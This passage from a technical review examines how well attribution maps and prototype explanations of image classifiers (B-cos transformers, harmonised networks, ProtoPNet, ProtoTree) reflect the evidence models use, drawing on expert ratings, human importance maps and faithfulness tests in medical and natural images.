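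Tran and colleagues say that training B-cos vision transformers from scratch lowers performance by about 2% on colon tissue and 3% on blood cells. These figures fit the F1 scores, but accuracy on blood cells sometimes fell further. It fell by 6.5 points for the smaller model and 7.8 for the larger one when they were trained with binary cross-entropy, the loss function that B-cos networks normally use. Tran and colleagues thought the maps from models trained with this loss function looked more interpretable, even though the models tended to classify worse.

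The models used for the second colon dataset had already been trained on the first and were trained a little further. The B-cos models had F1 scores 3.9 to 4.9 points higher in all four comparisons, but lower accuracy in three. The Swin version did better still, with higher F1 scores on both sets of images and higher accuracy on the colon tissue.

On the blood cells, the experts preferred the maps of the vision transformers that classified less well. A third expert suggested that the ordinary transformer might be overfitting to patterns in the dataset, which could be helping its performance. If so, the model could really have used the cell edges on its maps as evidence. The maps would then be accurate in showing those edges, even though an expert would be right to dislike that evidence.

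### From a preferred map to a learned feature

Even if many experts shared the preference, it would be a preference about maps, and it could show that the network learned relevant features only if the maps are faithful. Tran and colleagues did not test whether they are, which they could have done, for instance, by altering the nuclei in an image and measuring the change in the output.

Attention maps may not faithfully show what a network used. A patch's attention weight is only one factor in its influence. The network multiplies the weight by a list of numbers it has computed for the patch, and later steps can cancel the result. By the last layer, these numbers also contain information from other patches. A high weight at the position of a nucleus therefore doesn't prove that the network used the pixels of that nucleus.

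Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) noted in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* that attention scores can't explain a whole transformer. They built B-cos transformers with a built-in explanation that covers every layer, including attention. This explanation makes B-cos networks inherently interpretable, but Tran's experts saw no maps of it. Their preference is evidence about how B-cos training changes attention and post-hoc maps, not about the built-in explanation.

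The experts may also have preferred tidier maps, since a map's style is visible even when the model's name is removed. Attention maps from ordinary vision transformers are often fragmented, and those from the Swin transformer marked only a few spots. An expert looking for nuclei would naturally rank a map that covers all of them above one that marks three, but three may be enough to classify the tissue. A map's look can also depend on details that have little to do with medicine, such as the image shrinking that put a grid pattern on Kleinmann and colleagues' chest X-ray maps.

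A map can also look relevant without showing what separates one class from another. Tran and colleagues illustrate their results with an eosinophil, a white blood cell with a nucleus in two connected parts, large pink granules and dense chromatin (the material that contains the DNA). A map that covers the nucleus and the surrounding cytoplasm includes all three features, but it would look reasonable whichever type of white blood cell the network named, because they all have a nucleus and cytoplasm. Nuclei are usually dark in stained tissue, so a program that marked the dark pixels would highlight them without using a network.

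### The same pattern in several kinds of map

Tran and colleagues respond to some of this. They applied seven visualisation techniques to the eosinophil, including Grad-CAM and several versions of LRP, and report that the B-cos model focused on the cell's characteristic features in all seven. They argue that the features the model learned are therefore plausible to people "independent of the specific visualization technique used".

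This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one method. However, the seven techniques are not independent, because three depend on attention weights and three others are variants of LRP. The experts ranked only two of the seven, and the full comparison shows a single cell. In their more general discussion of the results, Tran and colleagues say that the pattern appears in "many" techniques.

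Comparing two networks by their maps also assumes that the mapping method works equally well on both, a problem that using more techniques doesn't solve. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) gives an example where a comparison depends on the method. Elangovan and Ting trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's maps from early and late in training, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. The table shows how much the early and late maps overlapped (1 means that they marked exactly the same area).

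| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable explanations come from InceptionV3 with LayerCAM, but from DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and method together, and that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method.

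Their experiment doesn't refute Tran and colleagues. It included no transformers or B-cos networks, and a map can be stable without being medically relevant. ResNet50V2 also came last with both methods, so some differences between models remain when the method changes. But Tran and colleagues, too, attribute a property they observed in maps to the model.

This matters for B-cos networks too. In the grid tests, Integrated Gradients scored about twice as high on a B-cos ResNet-50 as on an ordinary one. The B-cos network may have used more localised evidence, or the method may produce less noise on it. An expert couldn't tell which explanation is right by comparing the two networks' maps.

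### One radiologist and 30 mammograms

In other expert reviews, the explanation was more clearly part of the model. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes a 2022 study that trained ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant breast masses on mammograms. The model classified 68.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 65.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18. A radiologist with 16 years of experience then rated its prototypes, and its explanations for 15 benign and 15 malignant masses, from one to five.

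The radiologist first rated how specific each prototype was to its class, and judged about 88% of the malignant prototypes good but only 50% of the benign ones acceptable. Next, the radiologist compared the best-matching patch in each of the 30 images with its prototype, and found the two clinically similar in 20 of them. Finally, the radiologist rated whole explanations, each made up of the two most strongly activated prototypes. The explanations were satisfying for 89% of the masses that the network classified as malignant and 50% of those it classified as benign.

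Carloni also reports average scores, such as 4.1 for the malignant explanations and 2.8 for the benign ones. These are higher than ordinary averages would be, because Carloni weights each rating by its own value. For example, ratings of 1 and 5 average 4.3 instead of 3.

The review of matching patches is the most informative part, because it compares the network's measure of similarity with an expert's judgement. The radiologist rejected a third of the matches. Carloni concludes that the model's mathematical similarity differs from a radiologist's, and suggests that a radiologist draws on experience with other kinds of examination. The weak results for benign masses may have a similar cause. A suspicious edge can justify a recall even if it is visible in only one view. To call a mass benign, however, a radiologist has to study both views of the breast, and ProtoPNet classified one cropped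 image at a time.

The radiologist had no competing explanations to compare with these. Each one appeared alongside the network's classification, so agreeing with the classification could have made the explanation seem more convincing. Carloni acknowledges that a single reviewer isn't enough, because radiologists differ in their judgements. The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) omits this caution and reports high satisfaction "among radiologists", although only one reviewed the explanations.

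### Seven radiologists and an attention gate

A less favourable review comes from Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. Distal myopathy is a group of genetic muscle diseases. Their network looks for it in MRI scans by combining a ResNet-50 with a BagNet. An attention gate connects the two. For each position $i$, it uses features from both networks to compute a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, then multiplies the BagNet features $x_i$ by it:

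$$\hat{x}_i = \alpha_i x_i$$

The attention gate is part of the network's computation, but its map isn't a built-in explanation of the prediction, so the network isn't inherently interpretable in the sense used here. The classifier receives the gated features together with ungated averages of the features from both networks. Even if the gate set $\alpha_i$ to zero throughout a region, information from that region would still reach the classifier through those averages. The gated features also pass through further layers before they affect the result, so the map fails Lobet and Chiaromonte's condition that attributions form the prediction directly through a simple operation.

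Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also tested faithfulness, which the other two studies did not. They blurred each scan step by step, once starting with the most highlighted pixels and once with the least highlighted, and measured the average gap between the predicted probabilities. The score is 1 if only the highlighted pixels matter and 0 if the order makes no difference. The gate's average was 0.002, so on average the map gave almost no information about which pixels the prediction depended on. Scores for individual scans ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, which means the highlighted pixels mattered much more than the rest in some scans and less in others. Blurred scans may also be unlike anything in the training data, which could distort the scores.

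Seven radiologists then marked the relevant areas on five scans and reviewed the gate's maps for the same scans. Some found individual maps meaningful or fairly useful. But the radiologists described the highlighting as "very broad and generic" and complained of colour outside the relevant muscles. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

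The model classified about 95% of the scans correctly. Since the maps were poor guides to what it used, the radiologists' criticism doesn't show that it relied on the wrong parts of the scan. Likewise, favourable ratings of untested maps don't show that a model relied on the right parts.

The study also shows how much the assessment of a map can depend on which expert marks the scan. On one scan, 80% of the map's attribution fell inside the area a senior radiologist had marked. When the seven reviewers marked the scan themselves, the figure ranged from 0% to 84%.

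### Testing whether experts would notice the wrong evidence

A stronger study would have several experts rank every image and would report how far they agreed. One suitable measure is Kendall's $W$, which rescales the Friedman statistic to run from 0 to 1:

$$W = \frac{Q}{n(k-1)}$$

When the formula is used to measure agreement between experts, $n$ is the number of experts who rank the same $k$ maps, and $W$ is 1 if they all give the same ranking. The formula can also measure how consistent one expert's rankings are across images. In the earlier example with 50 images and four models, $W$ is 12/(50 × 3) = 0.08, even though p is below 0.01. Reporting both $W$ and p would help readers distinguish a strong shared preference from a slight one that was detectable because there were many images.

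It would also include models that are known to use the wrong evidence. Researchers could add a small mark to the training images of one class and train both B-cos and ordinary networks on them. They could then move the mark between images to confirm that the networks rely on it, as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-ray markers. The experts would see maps from these networks mixed with maps from normally trained ones. If they ranked both groups equally highly, their preference would be weak evidence of what a network had learned. Maps of the dark pixels, made without any network, would show how highly experts rank a map just for covering nuclei.

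The B-cos maps in such a study should come from the exact decomposition. An ordinary transformer has no equally exact map, so the fairest way to compare the networks is to change the images. Researchers could alter the nuclei in some copies of an image and the cell edges in others, then measure how much each network's output changes. If the B-cos network responded more to the nuclei and less to the edges than the ordinary one, this would support Tran and colleagues' claim regardless of how the maps looked. Researchers would need to train each design several times, because the evidence a network uses can vary from run to run.

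## Comparing and training models with human importance maps

Expert rankings depend on a few people judging finished maps. Researchers can also record which parts of an image people rely on, then compare any network's attribution map with that record. They can also train a network to match the record, as in the attribution-constrained networks described in the first section.

### How researchers record human evidence

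*Learning what and where to attend* (2018) introduced ClickMe, a dataset of human importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. The maps come from a game in which a person marks the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. The game copies those parts onto a blank canvas, and a VGG-16 network tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. The finished map gives each pixel the probability that a player clicked on it. Because their partner is a network, players may partly have learned what helps a network. Clicktionary, a similar game, pairs two people but covers only 200 photographs.

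Eye fixations show where people look, but people may not need those regions to name the object. SALICON, a collection of maps for 15,000 photographs, uses mouse data as a cheaper substitute for eye tracking. Clinicians usually draw boxes around abnormalities. A box can contain a lot of healthy tissue, and clinicians may disagree about where to draw it.

To score agreement, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, computed the Spearman correlation between the human map and the network's map for each image. People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so they divided the average result by the agreement between people:

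$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\rho(\text{network}, \text{people})}{\rho(\text{people}, \text{people})}$$

For the denominator, they randomly split the ClickMe players in half 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' maps. The average correlation was 0.66, so a network with a raw correlation of 0.25 scores 0.25/0.66, or 38%.

A map can score well above zero without depending on the image, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. When Fel and colleagues used the average ClickMe map as the prediction for every photograph, only 42 of the 84 networks they tested scored higher.

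### More accurate networks agreed less

Of the 84 networks in 2022, DenseNet-121 agreed most with the human maps, at 38%. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, classifying 85.8% of ImageNet images correctly, but its agreement was only 22%, the same as that of BagNet, which was 63% accurate. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose, and Clicktionary showed a similar trend. People had mostly marked animals' faces and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings.

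Fel and colleagues suggest that newer networks may have become better than people at ImageNet, or may be exploiting shortcuts in it. The maps could also be responsible. Each network's map was the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels. This makes the comparison consistent, but a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. BagNet's own exact heatmaps were not used, so the 22% does not measure its built-in explanation.

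### Training networks to match the maps

Researchers had used ClickMe maps for training before. In 2018, *Learning what and where to attend* reported that supervising an attention module added to a ResNet-50 with these maps made the network more accurate and better at predicting human maps. Applying the maps directly to the features of a ResNet-50 without the module didn't improve its performance.

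The "neural harmonizer" of Fel and colleagues works with any network that has a gradient. If $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\sum_i \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The function $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, so that the two maps are compared in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ then rescales both maps to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts. The loss combines a penalty on the difference between these parts with the usual classification loss and a penalty on large weights $\theta_j$.

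On images outside the training set, this raised a vision transformer's agreement from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4 points. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved in both measures, while EfficientNet-B0 gained agreement but hardly any accuracy.

Fel and colleagues also tried to test how people and networks use the important regions. They asked 199 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture contained an animal. Each picture showed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had found important, and noise covered the rest. They gave networks the same task and compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. The harmonised transformer followed the human curve much more closely than the ordinary one, although it had not been trained on this task.

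A good score on this test can't show that a network combines features as a person does. The pictures revealed pixels in order of their importance to people, and harmonisation trains a network to respond to exactly those pixels. Among networks without harmonisation, BagNet matched people most closely, even though it ignores how the patches of an image are arranged.

### Agreement without human maps

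Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, obtained high agreement without training on any human maps. They limited how fast a network's output can change. A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if, for any two images $x$ and $z$,

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \leq \|x - z\|$$

so the output never changes by more than the distance between the images.

A two-pixel example shows why this affects maps. Suppose the first pixel is 1 in one class and 0 in the other, and the second pixel varies at random between 0 and 1. The function $f(x) = x_1 - 0.5$ separates the classes by its sign, and it is 1-Lipschitz. Now add a ripple:

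$$h(x) = x_1 - 0.5 + 0.1\sin(100x_2)$$

The ripple never exceeds 0.1, so $h$ gives every image the same label as $f$. But its gradient for the second pixel is $10\cos(100x_2)$, which is larger in magnitude than its gradient of 1 for the first pixel on more than 90% of images. A gradient map of $h$ therefore usually marks the irrelevant pixel as more important. The Lipschitz condition rules $h$ out because moving $x_2$ from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 0.084.

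Serrurier and colleagues combine the constraint with a loss from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one collection of things onto another. For two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y=-1}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y=1}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, m - y f(x))\big]$$

The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. Because the function can't be steep, the largest possible gap equals the smallest average distance needed to move the images of one class onto those of the other. The last term penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin $m$ of it.

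They prove that the gradient of the best solution points along the line between an image and its partner in the other class. If the classes don't overlap and the margin is small enough, it also points to the nearest point on the boundary. In the example, the image (1, 0.7) has a score of 0.5 and a gradient of (1, 0). Moving 0.5 against the gradient reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.7), and moving 1 reaches (0, 0.7), an image of the other class. The gradient map therefore shows what must change for the image to switch class. An ordinary network's gradient often points to a change that alters the label without making the image look like the other class.

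A ResNet-50 trained this way agreed with ClickMe more closely than any of the more than 100 networks in the comparison, including a harmonised ResNet-50. It classified 67% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A version with twice as many parameters reached 70%. Training took three to six times as long.

Serrurier and colleagues conclude that their networks rely less on spurious correlations. This doesn't follow from the transport argument, which concerns differences between classes in the data and not what people find relevant. If every waterbird in the training images is on water, the smallest change that turns a waterbird into a landbird may also change the background.

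Their other measurements suggest that much of the gain comes from more faithful maps. They computed faithfulness correlation, as Rio-Torto and colleagues did for medical images, replacing the removed pixels with noise. On ImageNet, the gradient maps scored 0.240 for the constrained ResNet-50 and 0.004 for the ordinary one. On this test, the ordinary network's gradient map showed almost nothing about which pixels affected its output, so comparing it with a human map reveals little about whether the network and people use the same evidence. This also weakens the finding that accurate networks have become less aligned with people, because that finding relies on the same kind of map.

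### Penalising the wrong evidence

Harmonisation pulls a map towards the regions people use. An older approach only pushes the network away from regions it should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the loss

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

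The first term rewards correct answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The second term penalises any gradient at pixel $d$ of image $n$ if an annotator has set $A_{nd}$ to 1, meaning that the pixel should be irrelevant. The third term discourages large weights. Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients at relevant pixels, because a gradient can rightly be small when an image is far from the decision boundary.

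They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test. With a penalty for relying on the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as that network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

Another experiment used tiny images that could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. An ordinary network learned the corner rule every time, but penalizing reliance on the corners made it learn the top-row rule. Annotating 50 images, 0.2% of the training set, was enough if every training batch included some of them. So when the data allow several equally accurate solutions, a few human annotations can determine which one the network learns.

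### Guiding networks with boxes

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, applied the idea to ordinary photographs, which often contain several objects. Their annotations were boxes around the objects, and their preferred loss rewarded the share of positive attribution inside them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{positive attribution inside the boxes}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole image}}$$

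This lets the network use any part of the image within a box. An older loss compares the map with the box pixel by pixel, which pushes the map to fill the whole box, including any background in the corners.

B-cos networks responded better than the other networks to guidance at the level of input pixels. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, a guided B-cos ResNet-50 put 71.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes, with an F1 score of 79.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached at most 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%, and a ResNet-50 without biases reached 62.3%, with an F1 score of 68.9%.

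Boxes on 25 photographs, 1% of the training set, raised the share for a B-cos network by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. Enlarging the boxes by half made little difference. Stronger guidance generally lowered classification performance, though some networks improved on both measures. The drop makes sense because context is useful when the test photographs resemble the training ones. For example, a person in the picture makes a bicycle more likely.

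Relying on context fails when the background no longer correlates with the object. In the Waterbirds dataset, every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, but half of the test images show a bird on the opposite background. Rao and colleagues guided B-cos networks with boxes around the birds in 1% of the training images. They also trained networks to classify the background instead, treating everything outside the box as relevant. The table shows accuracy, and the worst group is waterbirds on land.

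| Training | Name the bird: worst group (%) | Name the bird: all (%) | Name the background: worst group (%) | Name the background: all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Reward attribution inside the relevant area | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| Match the relevant area pixel by pixel | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

Guidance changed the networks' behaviour as well as their maps. But with only two possible answers, 56.1% is little better than guessing, so the networks still relied heavily on the background. The reversed task shows that the loss pushes networks towards whichever region the annotation marks, whether or not people would use that region as evidence.

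### X-rays and eye fixations in 2026

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect seven conditions in chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. They trained 224 networks, using eight loss functions and four strengths of guidance. Except for an unguided baseline, each loss took the most highlighted half of each Grad-CAM map and penalised the share outside the boxes.

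In the example shown, fluid around the lungs, guidance lowered peak validation accuracy by about 1%. Across all seven conditions, median accuracy barely changed as guidance got stronger, but average accuracy fell and results became more variable. Stronger guidance also moved more of the total attribution into the boxes but left more boxes with no highlighting.

One of their scores, the share of the most highlighted pixels that lie inside the boxes, fell as the guidance became stronger, even though this share is exactly what the loss rewards. The published formula may partly explain this, because it counts pixels above a cut-off. That count stays the same when the weights change very slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The code may use a smoother version. Faruqui and Dubey call agreement with the boxes "spatial faithfulness", but in this report's terms it measures plausibility.

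In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Ethan Knights trained a vision transformer on 10,000 of the SALICON maps. Training changed only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the parameters. One part of the loss moved the model's Attention Rollout map closer to the human map, and the other kept the features passed to the classifier close to the original model's. A control model was trained the same way, but with each photograph paired with another photograph's map.

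The trained model matched human maps better than the original and the control on all five scores that Knights used. People look more at living things than at objects and more at small things than at large ones, relative to their area. The table shows the size of these preferences, where positive numbers mean a preference for living or small things.

| | Living things over objects | Small things over large |
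|---|---|---|
| People | +0.077 | +0.030 |
| Original transformer | +0.021 | −0.007 |
| Trained on mismatched maps | +0.025 | 0.000 |
| Trained on matching maps | +0.029 | +0.009 |

Both preferences moved toward human levels but stayed well short of them. Classification accuracy hardly changed. The ImageNet results were 222 times more likely if the two models were equally accurate than if they weren't. A similar procedure on a ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM, lowered the correlation with human maps from 0.39 to 0.11 and ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

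Knights argues that copying the human maps can't explain why the transformer's preference for large things reversed. But the human maps contain a preference for small things, so a good enough copy would contain it too. The unchanged accuracy is also less reassuring than it seems, because the loss kept the final features close to the originals and the classifier stayed fixed. Although the transformer's map changed, the model may be reaching its old answers largely as before.

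### Architecture or training objective?

The 1-Lipschitz networks differ from ordinary ones in both their layers and their loss, so their agreement with people could come from either. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the architecture fixed and changed only the objective. They used a classifier whose logits also define how probable an image is, so that training can pursue two goals:

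$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first goal on the right is discriminative (predict the label $y$ from the image $x$), and the second is generative (give real images a high probability). A number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks at 11 values of $\alpha$.

Agreement with ClickMe was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$. The training objective can therefore affect agreement on location, even when the architecture stays the same and no human maps are used in training. The experiment didn't vary the architecture, so it doesn't show that architecture is unimportant.

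The best balance also depended on the kind of human alignment being tested. It was around 0.5 or 0.6 for most of the other tests, including one on the mistakes people share when judging images, and about 0.8 for matching how uncertain people are about ambiguous pictures. A network tuned to match where people look would therefore not match people best on the other tests.

The ClickMe result also depends on an indirectly computed importance map. To save computation, the ImageNet networks worked on a compressed code of each image, so Chang Ortega and colleagues projected the gradients back to pixels through a separate network's decoder. Using the separate network alone gave lower agreement with the human maps, so the classifier's training contributed to the result.

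### The same place, a different feature

A network's importance map can closely match a human one even if the network has learned nothing about the object it classifies. Suppose someone adds a faint blue dot to the nose of every dog in a training set. People mark the dog's face as important, and a network that detects only the dot would also have a map centred on the face. Comparing the maps would not reveal the problem, but moving the dots to cats' noses would.

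Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, note that highlighted fur may explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat". A person and a network could both mark the fur while explaining different choices. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel argues that attribution maps may be insufficient because they show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there.

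Training on human maps adds another problem, because a network can reduce the loss without changing the evidence it uses to classify images. The ripple in the two-pixel example was too small to alter any label, yet it largely determined the gradient map. A similar ripple over the regions people mark would make a network's map look human. There is no evidence that harmonised networks contain such ripples, but better agreement with human maps on new photographs can't rule them out.

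A network can also satisfy a penalty on gradients in the wrong places while still relying on those places. The grey squares in the digit experiment had only ten shades in training. A network's output could be flat around each of those shades and jump between them. Its gradient on the squares would then be zero for every training image, even if the squares decided the answer. Ross and colleagues could rule this out because they randomised the shades in the test images and accuracy recovered.

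## Whether model and human agree on which image parts look alike

Prototype networks show more than an importance map because they pair each region they use with a training-image patch meant to look like it. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best known of these networks.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet first uses an ordinary convolutional backbone to turn a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, each a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes, 2,000 in all.

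For each prototype $p$, the network measures the distance to all 49 feature vectors $z$, converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest:

$$s_p = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

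The logit for a species is a weighted sum of the similarity scores. For most of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. A final stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the explanation consists mainly of evidence for a species rather than evidence against other species.

Besides the usual classification loss, training uses one term that pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the correct species and another that pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. The network then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same species. This step, called projection, lets a program show the prototype as a picture. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it doesn't change predictions that were correct and reasonably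 confident.

ProtoPNet shows a match by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and drawing a rectangle around the highest 5% of values. The version published in 2019 classified 76.1% to 80.2% of cropped bird photographs correctly, depending on the backbone. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary network with the same backbone, and sometimes higher.

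### ProtoTree: a sequence of decisions

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point has one prototype $p$, and the network compares it with the closest feature vector in the image, $z^*$. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

$$P(\text{right}) = e^{-\|z^*-p\|}$$

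and the left-hand branch gets the rest. An image therefore reaches every leaf of the tree with some probability, which is the product of the probabilities along the path. Each leaf holds its own probabilities for the species, and the prediction is their weighted average.

In an example from Nauta and colleagues, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. If the distances to these three prototypes are 0.1, 0.1 and 2, the probabilities along the path are 0.90, 0.90 and 1 − 0.14 = 0.86, and the image reaches that leaf with a probability of about 0.7. Once trained, the tree can follow one branch at each decision without losing accuracy. It has about 200 prototypes but needs only eight decisions for an average photograph, so a person can read the whole path.

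### What the explanation assumes

In both networks, the explanation makes sense only if patches with close feature vectors also look alike to people. Chen and colleagues infer from a small distance that the patch contains "a similar concept" to the prototype, but a small distance doesn't guarantee this. The backbone computes the vectors, and the only labels in the training loss are species labels. Two patches that help identify the same species can therefore have close vectors even if they don't look alike to people.

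Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for the assumption, though it comes from their own inspection of the network they designed. The patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. The exceptions were usually patches of background, which a program can find and remove.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, state the assumption that two patches look similar to ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a human. If ProtoPNet matches patches that look different to people, its explanations will seem absurd. If it fails to match patches that look the same to people, it must be responding to something people can't see. ProtoTree is especially vulnerable to missed matches because its predictions also depend on the absence of a match.

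### Changes that people hardly notice

Hoffmann and colleagues tested both directions in 2021. In one experiment, they searched for tiny changes to a photograph that would move a prototype's best match to another part of it. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In their examples, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach with a very high similarity score, and the model still predicted the correct species.

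With a ResNet-18 backbone, noise designed to mislead the network moved the match of at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs. Training the network on altered images reduced this to 34.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. These results show that the network and people don't always agree on which image parts look alike. They give little indication of how often the two disagree on ordinary photographs, which don't contain such noise.

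In the other, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues strongly JPEG-compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as could happen if the pictures came from different sources. Compression leaves marks that people barely notice. When the researchers removed the compression from a test image, its similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions of the bird looked the same. They then trained new networks on images that each had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever the species. The table shows accuracy on test images with the same 100 species compressed, and on the uncompressed originals.

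| Backbone | Compressed by species in training: same compression in test (%) | No compression in test (%) | Compressed at random in training: compression by species in test (%) | No compression in test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Removing the compression changed only the images of the 100 compressed species. If the networks were about 80% accurate on the other half, they must have recognised fewer than a fifth of the birds whose images had lost their compression marks. The explanations had shown heads and wings next to similar heads and wings, so a person reading them would have had no reason to suspect that the match depended on compression.

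### Asking people whether the matches look alike

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a mixture of cats, dogs and their relatives, then recruited participants online to judge the results. Davoodi et al. replaced ProtoPNet's overly broad rectangles with outlines that followed the heatmap more closely.

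In 1,104 comparisons, participants saw prototypes from two methods and chose the one that better marked an identifying part of the subject. They chose prototypes from TesNet, a variant that pushes the prototypes of each class to differ from one another, 73.26% of the time. This test measures whether a prototype makes sense by itself. To test likeness, Davoodi and colleagues showed participants two pairs, each made up of a prototype and the region the network had matched with it, and asked which pair was more alike. They also ran both tests with the options "both" and "none" added, which gives a rough idea of how many prototypes and matches people found acceptable. The table covers four of the networks. ProtoPool is a variant that shares prototypes between classes.

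| Network | Prototype preferred (%) | Prototype acceptable (%) | Match preferred (%) | Match acceptable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 51.7 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoTree | 63.6 | 89.6 | 51.9 | 35.0 |
| TesNet | 73.3 | 95.2 | 71.9 | 43.0 |
| ProtoPool | 47.4 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 31.7 |

People accepted even the best network's matches less than half the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the instructions still asked participants to choose the closer pair, so some may have passed over an acceptable match when the other was better. But TesNet's prototypes scored 95% in the same task format, so the format alone can't explain scores this low. The contrast between prototypes and matches is clearest for ProtoTree, where people found nine in ten prototypes sensible but only about a third of matches.

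Other studies also found that models and people often disagree about which image parts look alike. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's. The radiologist who reviewed ProtoPNet's mammogram explanations rejected a third of the matches. In FunnyBirds, only about half of the patches shared any body part with their prototype.

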